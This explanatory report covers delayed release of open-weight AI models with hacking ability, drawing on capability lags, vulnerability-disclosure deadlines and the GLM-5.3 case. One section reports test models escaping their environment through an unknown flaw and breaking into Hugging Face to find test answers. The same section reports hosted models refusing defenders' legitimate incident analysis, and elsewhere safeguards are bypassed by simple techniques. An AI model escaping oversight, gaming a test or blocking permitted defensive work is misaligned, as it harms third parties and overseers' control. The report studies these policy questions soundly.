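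The first test used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

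The second test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

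AISI concluded that open weights trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This comparison over time is less firm than the 2026 figures because AISI has not published a breakdown by model for 2025, as Commey notes. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges than to the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them, and the ranges lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected network. It may have slightly underestimated what the open models can do because it did not tune them for best performance. It also warned that the result does not show how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

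AISI has since answered part of that question. In July, it and CAISI, the American evaluation center, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When asked to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in about half the cases.

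By December the next version had caught up with the closed models of early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched that June model on three new ranges with stronger security measures, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same, while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen. Moonshot had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive ability before launch, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so the gap might otherwise have been smaller.

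The research group Epoch AI got a similar result for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index that combines hacking tests.

Estimates for general capability vary more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of the first public closed model to reach a given score and the release of open weights that matched it. The count was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 95 for K3, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind on hacking.

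| Open-weight model | Capability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, ranges | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | Raschka |
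| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, new ranges | About 5 months, counted to the release of its weights | AISI |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide. For example, Z.AI placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test.

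A developer should therefore use the lag for the capability it is worried about. All the detailed figures above concern hacking or general ability and do not carry over to biology. They also start from public release, though companies may have had equally capable private models earlier, as Raschka points out.

### What a lone developer's delay can buy

When a developer acts alone, a delay holds attackers back only until someone else publishes a comparable model. If the developer plans to wait six months and a rival posts equivalent weights after two, the delay holds attackers back for two months. It holds them back for even less time if they can get the capability another way, such as by stealing weights. Waiting for a defense milestone has the same limit. If hospitals need a year to install some protection and comparable weights will appear in five months, waiting for the hospitals will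 keep the capability from attackers for at most five months.

The measured lag of 4 to 7 months is a reasonable first estimate of this limit only for a developer whose model is as good as the best closed ones. Most open-weight developers have weaker models. For them, the limit depends on how long their model would stay ahead of other open models, which can be only weeks.

Z.AI, for example, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On July 27, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on the AISI and CAISI tests. If Z.AI had held GLM-5.2 back for six months from June 16, that level of capability would have stayed out of public downloads for only 41 days. Attackers could also have used the hosted K3 from July 16, and its safeguards did not stop the evaluators from attempting attacks with it. K3's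 lead was also brief. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to hold its weights for only two weeks.

Some attackers may be unable to run a model that anyone can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run K3, according to Commey. A state or a large criminal group could rent them, but a teenager with a gaming computer could not. If GLM-5.2 runs on much less hardware, withholding it would still have held back some low-skill attackers after July 27. They might have paid another company to run K3 for them, but that would depend on the price. AISI estimated that one long run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. A cheaper model can therefore add to the danger even when it is no more capable than those already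 available.

The limit also depends on what other developers do. If the few companies that publish the strongest open weights all agreed to wait six months, comparable weights would appear later and each company's delay would protect people for longer. Hosting a model during the delay can shorten that protection, because competitors can train on its answers and catch up sooner.

A developer can't know any of this exactly in advance, but it can write down its estimates. Commey recommends a release memorandum that names the groups affected, lists the substitutes available to each, and estimates how much capability the release would add by a stated date. It should also list events that would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a sharp fall in running costs. Some of these events are easy to foresee. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights, so any developer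 holding back a weaker model had time to reconsider.

### Defenders whom hosted models turned away

A delay also hurts defenders, because a hosted model may refuse work they need done. This happened to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

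Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct what had happened using leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

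The attack came from OpenAI's models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals deliberately weakened. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) took the episode as a clear example of open models making cyber defense easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

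The incident does show that a customer can pay for a hosted model and still be unable to use it in an emergency. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only about a month. If Z.AI had held them back until August, Hugging Face would have had to find another model. An older open model might have worked, but nobody has tested this. Hugging Face has not named the providers that blocked it, and Commey notes that there is no record of how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could have lifted one.

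The incident also doesn't show that the weights had to be public. Commey suggests that a provider could give verified responders a mode with fewer refusals, or that an organization such as Hugging Face could receive a private copy in advance. A developer could arrange either during a closed deployment. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

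### Models that only the developer can use

According to Commey, OpenAI's later investigation found that the main cause was a research model used only inside the company. A separate objection to delay is based on the fact that developers can still use models they withhold from the public.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, warns of the risk when a company keeps a finished model from the public while employees use it to build the next one. The longer the delay, the further the company's private tools pull ahead of everyone else's. If AI eventually does most AI research, the model used inside the company will shape its successors, including any unintended goals they have. By the time the public sees a dangerous successor, it may be too late to intervene. A small group that controls the best private models could also gain extreme power over everyone else, and outsiders would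 have little idea of what those models could do. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

The post acknowledges a strong argument for delay, which is that public access lets competitors use the model for their own AI research and could speed up the whole field. Delay probably also reduces misuse in the short term. The author thinks the effect over one to five years is unclear and the longer-term effect is likely bad, because society would have had less practice with capable models. The author is far from confident about this.

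The objection is to delaying any public access, so it applies only partly to a delay in publishing weights. Once everyone can use the hosted model, outsiders can see what it does and benefit from it. They still need the company's permission, and Commey adds that the company has a financial reason to keep requiring it, since hosting brings in revenue and data about users. Open release can also be self-serving, for instance when it undercuts a competitor's product while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

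The objection is strongest during the stage when only selected defenders have access. The post's author thinks this stage provides few of the benefits of public deployment, but it also gives defenders their head start. A developer could reduce the conflict by agreeing not to use the model to build its successor until the public has access. For models that can do nearly all AI research themselves, the author would make it the norm for developers to release a model publicly before using it for internal research.

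## Setting the length of a fixed delay

The best-tested fixed delays come from software security. Many researchers who warn a vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) about a flaw publish the details after a set number of days, even if the vendor has not fixed it. The researcher roughly corresponds to a developer holding back a model's weights, and the vendor to the defenders.

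### Why researchers stopped waiting for the fix

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the economics of such deadlines. In the model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor decides when to release a patch. If the body publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone can fix it. If it promises to keep quiet until the patch is ready, the vendor has little reason to hurry, since its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. The best deadline falls in between, leaving time to write a patch but making the vendor work faster than it otherwise would. Someone setting a deadline therefore can't just measure how long vendors take today, because that depends partly on the deadline they face.

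Google's experience fits the model. For over a decade, its security researchers let vendors choose the publication date, so the details of a flaw normally stayed private until the fix was out. This was in effect a defense milestone without a backstop date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero, a Google team started in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

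By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under this rule and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline 95.5% of the time. From February 2015 until Project Zero dropped the option in November 2026, a vendor could get 14 extra days by committing to release the fix within them. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks, so the extension raised the share fixed in time from about 85% to 97%.

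It is harder to say how much of this the deadline caused. Project Zero found that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Schoen (2022) reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, but warned that the numbers were small and could also reflect changes in which products the team examined. There was no comparison group without deadlines. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed other repairs. With a model release, a maintainer rushing to fix flaws found with the developer's model might likewise put off fixing something worse.

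The deadline also applied to the release of a patch, and a patch protects only the people who install it. In 2020, Project Zero tried publishing vulnerability details on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, hoping that vendors would release patches early to give users time to install them. Willis (2021) saw no significant change in how quickly vendors produced patches. The team then adopted the "90+30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch. If they met that deadline, Project Zero waited until 30 days after the patch's release to publish the details.

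Distributing a fix can take much longer than writing it. Schoen looked at 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects and found that it took an average of 9 days to write and post a fix, then 37 more to ship it in a release. For some other products, the fix must also pass through a second company. Willis (2025) describes cases in which one company has fixed a component, such as a chip driver, but the companies that build it into their products have not yet passed the fix on. A developer that bases its delay on how fast maintainers write patches could therefore publish the weights while most users are still exposed.

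### How AI shortened the deadlines

In 2021, Willis expected to start shortening the 90 days soon, perhaps moving to 84+28 in 2022. Project Zero instead kept 90+30 until November 13, 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced its replacement in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time after a patch. The period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

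Silvanovich gives two reasons for this that involve attackers' use of AI. AI helps attackers find the same flaws independently, so keeping a report secret protects users for less time. It also helps them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after the patch is released no longer protects users much.

Attackers and researchers sometimes found the same flaws even before AI could help them. Willis (2020) wrote that the team regularly found that attackers had already exploited a flaw it was reporting. This now seems more common. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how a security expert named Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other researchers had reported it over six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* adds that Anand wants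 researchers to push for shorter deadlines, since whoever finds a flaw is probably not the only one who knows about it.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's 90-day period. From January 1, 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic also cites rediscovery, and adds that models can now help write fixes. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45, so the two companies disagree about whether secrecy after a patch is still useful. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

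Project Zero is moving to a 30-day deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. Vendors also worried that a very short deadline could make them fix newly reported flaws before more severe ones, and that a vendor that cannot meet a deadline may stop trying.

The argument for shorter deadlines applies to model weights to the extent that attackers can find substitutes, but the specific deadline lengths do not carry over. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term, because each report usually covers only one of several flaws that a working attack needs, and a patch normally follows soon after a missed deadline. The weights of a model that finds flaws and writes exploits by itself would permanently give attackers much more help. Vendors receive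 a finished report from Project Zero, whereas defenders with early access to a model may first have to find the flaws. Both differences are reasons for a delay longer than 30 days.

### The chance that defenses come first

A period of exclusive access gives defenders a useful head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey gives the chance of this. Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t the length of the delay in years. If both rates are constant, the chance that defenses come first is

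m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

At any moment u during the delay, defenders finish with probability m × e^(−mu) per unit of time, and attackers still lack a substitute with probability e^(−su). Integrating the product of these from 0 to t gives the formula. The first factor, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would finish first if the weights stayed private forever. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the delay ends.

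Commey uses m = 2.5 as an illustration, which means defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy. With s = 0.95, as before, attackers take a little over a year. The table shows the outcomes for different delays. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Delay | Defenders deploy first | Attackers find a substitute first | Neither happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 3% | 88% |
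| Three months | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Six months | 60% | 23% | 18% |
| Twelve months | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| No release | 72% | 28% | – |

Most of the benefit comes in the first six months. By then, one side or the other has finished in 82% of cases, and a longer delay can only affect the remaining 18%. Another six months adds about 11 percentage points to the defenders' chance, and waiting indefinitely adds only 2 more. At these rates, a developer that wants to give defenders an even chance needs a delay of about four months. A 70% chance requires almost a year, and even an unlimited delay would not reach 75%.

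Helping defenders work faster can improve their chance of success more than giving them more time. Doubling the delay from six months to twelve raises that chance from 60% to 70%, while doubling their deployment rate and keeping the delay at six months raises it to 80%. A developer might therefore get more protection by paying engineers to install patches at hospitals than by extending the delay.

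The formula treats the defenders' speed as fixed, but Arora and colleagues found that a deadline can change it. If defenders facing a six-month deadline deployed 40% faster than they would with twelve months, both delays would give them the same 70% chance, and the shorter delay would give the public the weights six months sooner. Project Zero saw a speed-up of about that size at one vendor, but it took years of repeated deadlines, and nobody has measured how a single deadline for a model release would affect defenders.

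A long delay can also achieve very little. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to deploy (m = 0.5) and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute (s = 4). A one-year delay gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and an unlimited delay would still leave that chance at about 11%. Developers need evidence about how quickly defenders deploy to know whether a delay would help this little, and few will have that evidence before the closed deployment starts.

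Several simplifications make the formula overstate the benefit of short delays. It describes one typical deployment that could finish on the first day, but a real patch has to be tested and distributed, so the true chance at two weeks is probably below 9%. The formula also assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model and that no rival releases a comparable one, although open weights have recently trailed closed models by only 4 to 7 months at hacking. If a rival published comparable weights after four months, a developer planning to wait a year would get the 50% chance of a four-month delay, not the 70% chance of a full year.

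Commey's fuller model, which also counts costs and benefits to society, gives a best delay of 1.72 years at the same rates. This is much longer than the table suggests because the model includes the benefit of postponing both misuse and the loss of control over the weights. Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. If waiting has any downside, a delay whose only benefit is the head start should shrink toward zero as attackers find substitutes faster.

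### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Commey's formula treats deployment as a single event. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) break it into steps in *The Oracle's Gambit* and ask which delay a lab should choose. The lab moves first and decides how many weeks the defender has a new model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks.

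Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on which model that side has. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and it reaches everyone after about nine weeks. The paper bases this figure on the software industry's average repair time. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week until the patch has reached everyone. It can also wait for the patch and work out an exploit from that.

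The paper's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview show why the difference in length matters. Each week, an attacker using that model has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw and, after finding it, a 26% chance of building an exploit, so it needs about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). With the same model, the defender's weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for writing the patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping takes another week, so the defender needs about 10 weeks on average, before users have installed anything. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's chances drop to 22% and 14%, and it needs about 12 weeks. So if only the defender has the new model, it can expect to ship the patch before the attacker has an exploit.

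Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the attacker's and defender's capabilities matters more than the level they share. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where a loss of 1 is a week's damage from a flaw that nobody has patched. Better models sped up both sides, but in the game they don't make users install patches faster. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides does not give the defender this advantage.

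For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the lab's best choice was to give the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate release, this improved the defender's welfare by 3.48, about a quarter of its losses, and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic ran a real program of this kind, Project Glasswing, in which Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. That was roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is evidence that early access can be useful, but it is little evidence that 24 weeks is the right length.

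The weakest part of the calculation is the success rates, which nobody measured. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts, from a malware specialist to a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. They tested the result on one flaw, drawing 150 random variations around those estimates for each of four model upgrades. Giving the defender early access was the best option in 80% to 95% of the draws. But five roles played by the same model can share the same mistakes, which varying the numbers around their average answer would not reveal. If the estimates of how quickly defenders test patches were too high, for example, all of the draws would be based on that error.

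The length of 24 weeks also depends on assumptions that the evidence does not settle. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay is 12 weeks. The paper stops at three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly, while Mozilla alone had hundreds. A longer list might require a longer delay, but a real company can work on many flaws at once, which the game does not allow. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which the best delay was neither zero nor the maximum. They say the result identifies a strategy and not a precise duration.

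The game has no leaks or substitutes, and the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the chosen day. At Commey's illustrative rate, an attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and defenders would have a 58% chance of deploying first. The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has progressed, which no real defender can do.

The 168 days cover only the time when the defender alone has the new model, so an open-weight developer cannot count months of public hosted access toward them. The game also makes no extra allowance for the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

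The lab in the paper can only release the model immediately, delay it for a fixed time, or embargo it fully. It cannot wait until the patch has reached 90% of users, so the paper cannot show whether a fixed date works better than a milestone. The paper's more robust result is that defenders should have access first, for long enough to ship and install patches.

### What a date does well

The main practical advantages of a date are that people can check it, plan around it and feel pressure from it. Neither Commey's formula nor the game captures these advantages.

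Checking a date takes almost no effort. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists each flaw the team has reported, with its vendor, product and deadline but no technical details. One entry is for a flaw in Apple's macOS, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Checking whether a vendor has fixed a flaw is much harder. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to exchange several messages with a vendor before they agreed, particularly when the code ran on the vendor's own servers. With AI, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer keep up with these discussions. The team still plans to track fixes, but they no longer affect when it publishes.

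Project Zero's experience is important evidence for anyone choosing between a date and a milestone. After more than a decade of disclosures, Project Zero removed the condition from its rule because judging it took too much work. That condition was also simpler than most defense milestones, since it usually concerned one flaw and one vendor.

A date is credible only if the person who set it keeps to it. Google (2015) concluded early on that deadlines improved patch times "especially when enforced consistently". Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions when publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale and a delay could help prevent it. The team records these exceptions publicly and has granted five in twelve years. One was for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which vendors got 216 days.

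Anthropic has been less strict. When it announced its shorter deadlines, it said that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the existing 90-day limit, and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. That may have been reasonable if the maintainers were overloaded, but it gives others a reason to doubt the next deadline.

Defenders can fit a fixed date into their normal schedule. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, which Schoen suspects is why it averaged 83 days per fix and needed the two-week extension for 15 of 80 flaws. Project Zero introduced that extension after cases such as a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. A model developer can avoid the same problem by asking the main defenders for their update schedules before choosing a date. It should also announce the date early. Project Zero gave vendors more than a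 year's notice of its 30-day deadline so they could improve their processes first.

A deadline creates more pressure when others can see who missed it. With a software flaw, everyone knows which vendor is late. A model release affects thousands of organizations, so each can blame the others or the developer. The developer could make responsibility clearer by sending each maintainer the flaws the model found in their software and publishing a list like Project Zero's, showing who received a report and when the weights will be released. This would not help a volunteer who has no time to write a patch, or a hospital with nobody to install one.

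A fixed delay also puts pressure on defenders only if they believe that the developer will release the model even if they are not ready. Project Zero could convince vendors that it would keep to its deadlines because it had published unpatched flaws before and considered the harm to users small. A developer whose model could cause a catastrophe would find it much harder to release on schedule. Defenders who expect a postponement have less reason to hurry. If they are still unprepared on the release date, the developer must either release the model and expose the public to harm, or postpone and confirm that its dates can move.

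## Verifying and gaming a fixed delay

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on August 14, 2026, it warned that the model was unusually good at hacking and promised to publish the weights in two weeks. It published them on August 28. Outsiders could easily check that Z.ai met the date, but they still can't tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

### What Z.ai promised

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on 41 known browser flaws, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4%. Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

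In a post quoted by traeai, Z.ai said that selected security partners would first evaluate the model "in controlled settings". The Chinese announcement was more specific. According to 杨's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai would complete a safety evaluation and harden the model before releasing the weights, limiting its ability to attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defense. Axios described a separate program in which open-source maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code.

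On launch day, Z.ai also opened a public register of flaws that it said its models had found. The Italian technology company noze read the register on August 18, and its *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. The security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the flaws, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities another 537. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names other partners, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The register had more than 2,400 flaws on the first day, so most of the searching came before the two weeks began. Earlier GLM models may have done some of it.

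None of these accounts mentions anything that could have moved the date, such as a test score, a number of patches or an objection from a partner. Nor do they explain what Z.ai would have done if the hardening had failed. Tse and colleagues describe the release as following the completion of safety work, which sounds like a condition. But Z.ai decided for itself when the work was complete and had already announced the day, so outsiders couldn't distinguish that condition from a fixed date.

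### Checking the date

Three sources give different accounts of the release date for GLM-5.3's weights. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai announced the download on the evening of August 28, exactly two weeks after launch. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a follow-up from early September, dates the release to August 25, three days early. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, writes that the announced date lapsed and that the weights had been available since August 28.

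The promise was also harder to check because its reported wording varied. 杨's article has both "two weeks after" launch and "within two weeks", and SemiAnalysis quotes a third version, "publicly available soon in two weeks". August 28 satisfies all three, so Z.ai seems to have kept its date. noze doesn't explain the earlier date it gives. That may be the day Z.ai created the page on Hugging Face, since a company can do that before making the files public.

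A developer can avoid this confusion by naming a calendar date, a time zone and the page where the files will appear. On that day, someone independent of the company should download the files and publish their checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The checksums also identify the released version. Z.ai had promised to modify its model during the wait, so the released weights should have differed from those it hosted on August 14.

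### Checking the work

It is much harder to check what Z.ai did with the two weeks. When it released the weights, the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to 凤凰网. Neither that article nor the model card gives any results.

The card also casts some doubt on the hardening. Its hacking scores are the same as those Z.ai announced at launch, including 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws. Z.ai may have reused the old scores without retesting the model after hardening it. If it did retest, the hardening left these abilities intact, though it could still have taught the model to refuse more requests.

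If Z.ai did strengthen the refusals, they remained weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. They don't compare GLM-5.3 before and after the two weeks, so their result shows that the released model was easy to misuse but not whether the hardening had any effect.

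The register could provide better evidence about repairs. When noze read it on August 18, Z.ai had disclosed 53 flaws and was keeping 2,383 under embargo, which means withholding the details while maintainers work on a fix. These figures don't show how many flaws had patches, because a patched flaw can stay under embargo until users have installed the fix. If the register also gave the dates when each maintainer received the report and when the patch came out, anyone could count the repairs made between August 14 and August 28.

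It is also unclear what special access the security partners had. 杨 reports that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from launch day, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month. The partners may have had earlier access or a version with fewer refusals. But attackers could subscribe too, so defenders may have had no head start during the two weeks.

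### How much patching fits into two weeks

Suppose that every maintainer had a patch ready on August 14, and that a system takes 63 days on average to install one. With the same constant-rate formula that Commey uses, the share of systems protected after t days is

1 − e^(−t/63)

After 14 days, when Z.ai published the weights, this gives 1 − e^(−14/63), or about 20% of systems protected. If the patches had taken a week to write, only 11% would have been protected by then. Even with patches ready on the first day, it would have taken until day 44 to protect half of the systems.

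This estimate is rough because some programs update themselves within days and others almost never do. It also favors Z.ai by assuming that every patch was ready at the start. Under the 90-day deadline common at the time, maintainers who received a report on launch day would have had until November 12 to produce a fix.

Two weeks can be enough for a single flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) gives 14 days as the longest embargo that the Openwall security mailing lists accept. But those lists deal with individual flaws, while Z.ai's partners had reported more than two thousand, and someone has to confirm each one. In an earlier research project cited by noze, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws. Z.ai's findings had already passed some verification, according to ChinaTechNews, but maintainers would still have had to understand and fix the flaws.

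### What happened after the release

Fasano and colleagues report that on September 17, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

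Epoch AI ran a more realistic test, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' machines. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to turn the published fixes into an attack.

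The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 building the test environment and doing trial runs. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts against Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

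This is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can be dangerous, but it reveals little about the two-week hold. The six versions came out at least 20 days after the weights, and the attacks started from fixes that Mozilla had only just written. Patching in August could not have removed flaws that Mozilla had not yet found, though a search that month might have found the unpublished one. The researchers also paid to use the model through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and it refused none of their requests. A subscriber might therefore have been able to mount a similar attack while Z.ai was still holding the weights, though Z.ai could have banned that subscriber if it had noticed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open weights help attackers more than defenders overall.

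In October, security researchers and software makers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". These disclosures are poor evidence about GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. A disclosure also doesn't show that an attack took place, since a defender can find a flaw first.

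### Would an earlier release have been fine?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by writing on August 17 that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few weeks after the weights came out. He saw little public evidence that the release had changed much, even though he considered GLM-5.3 as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, security incidents would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

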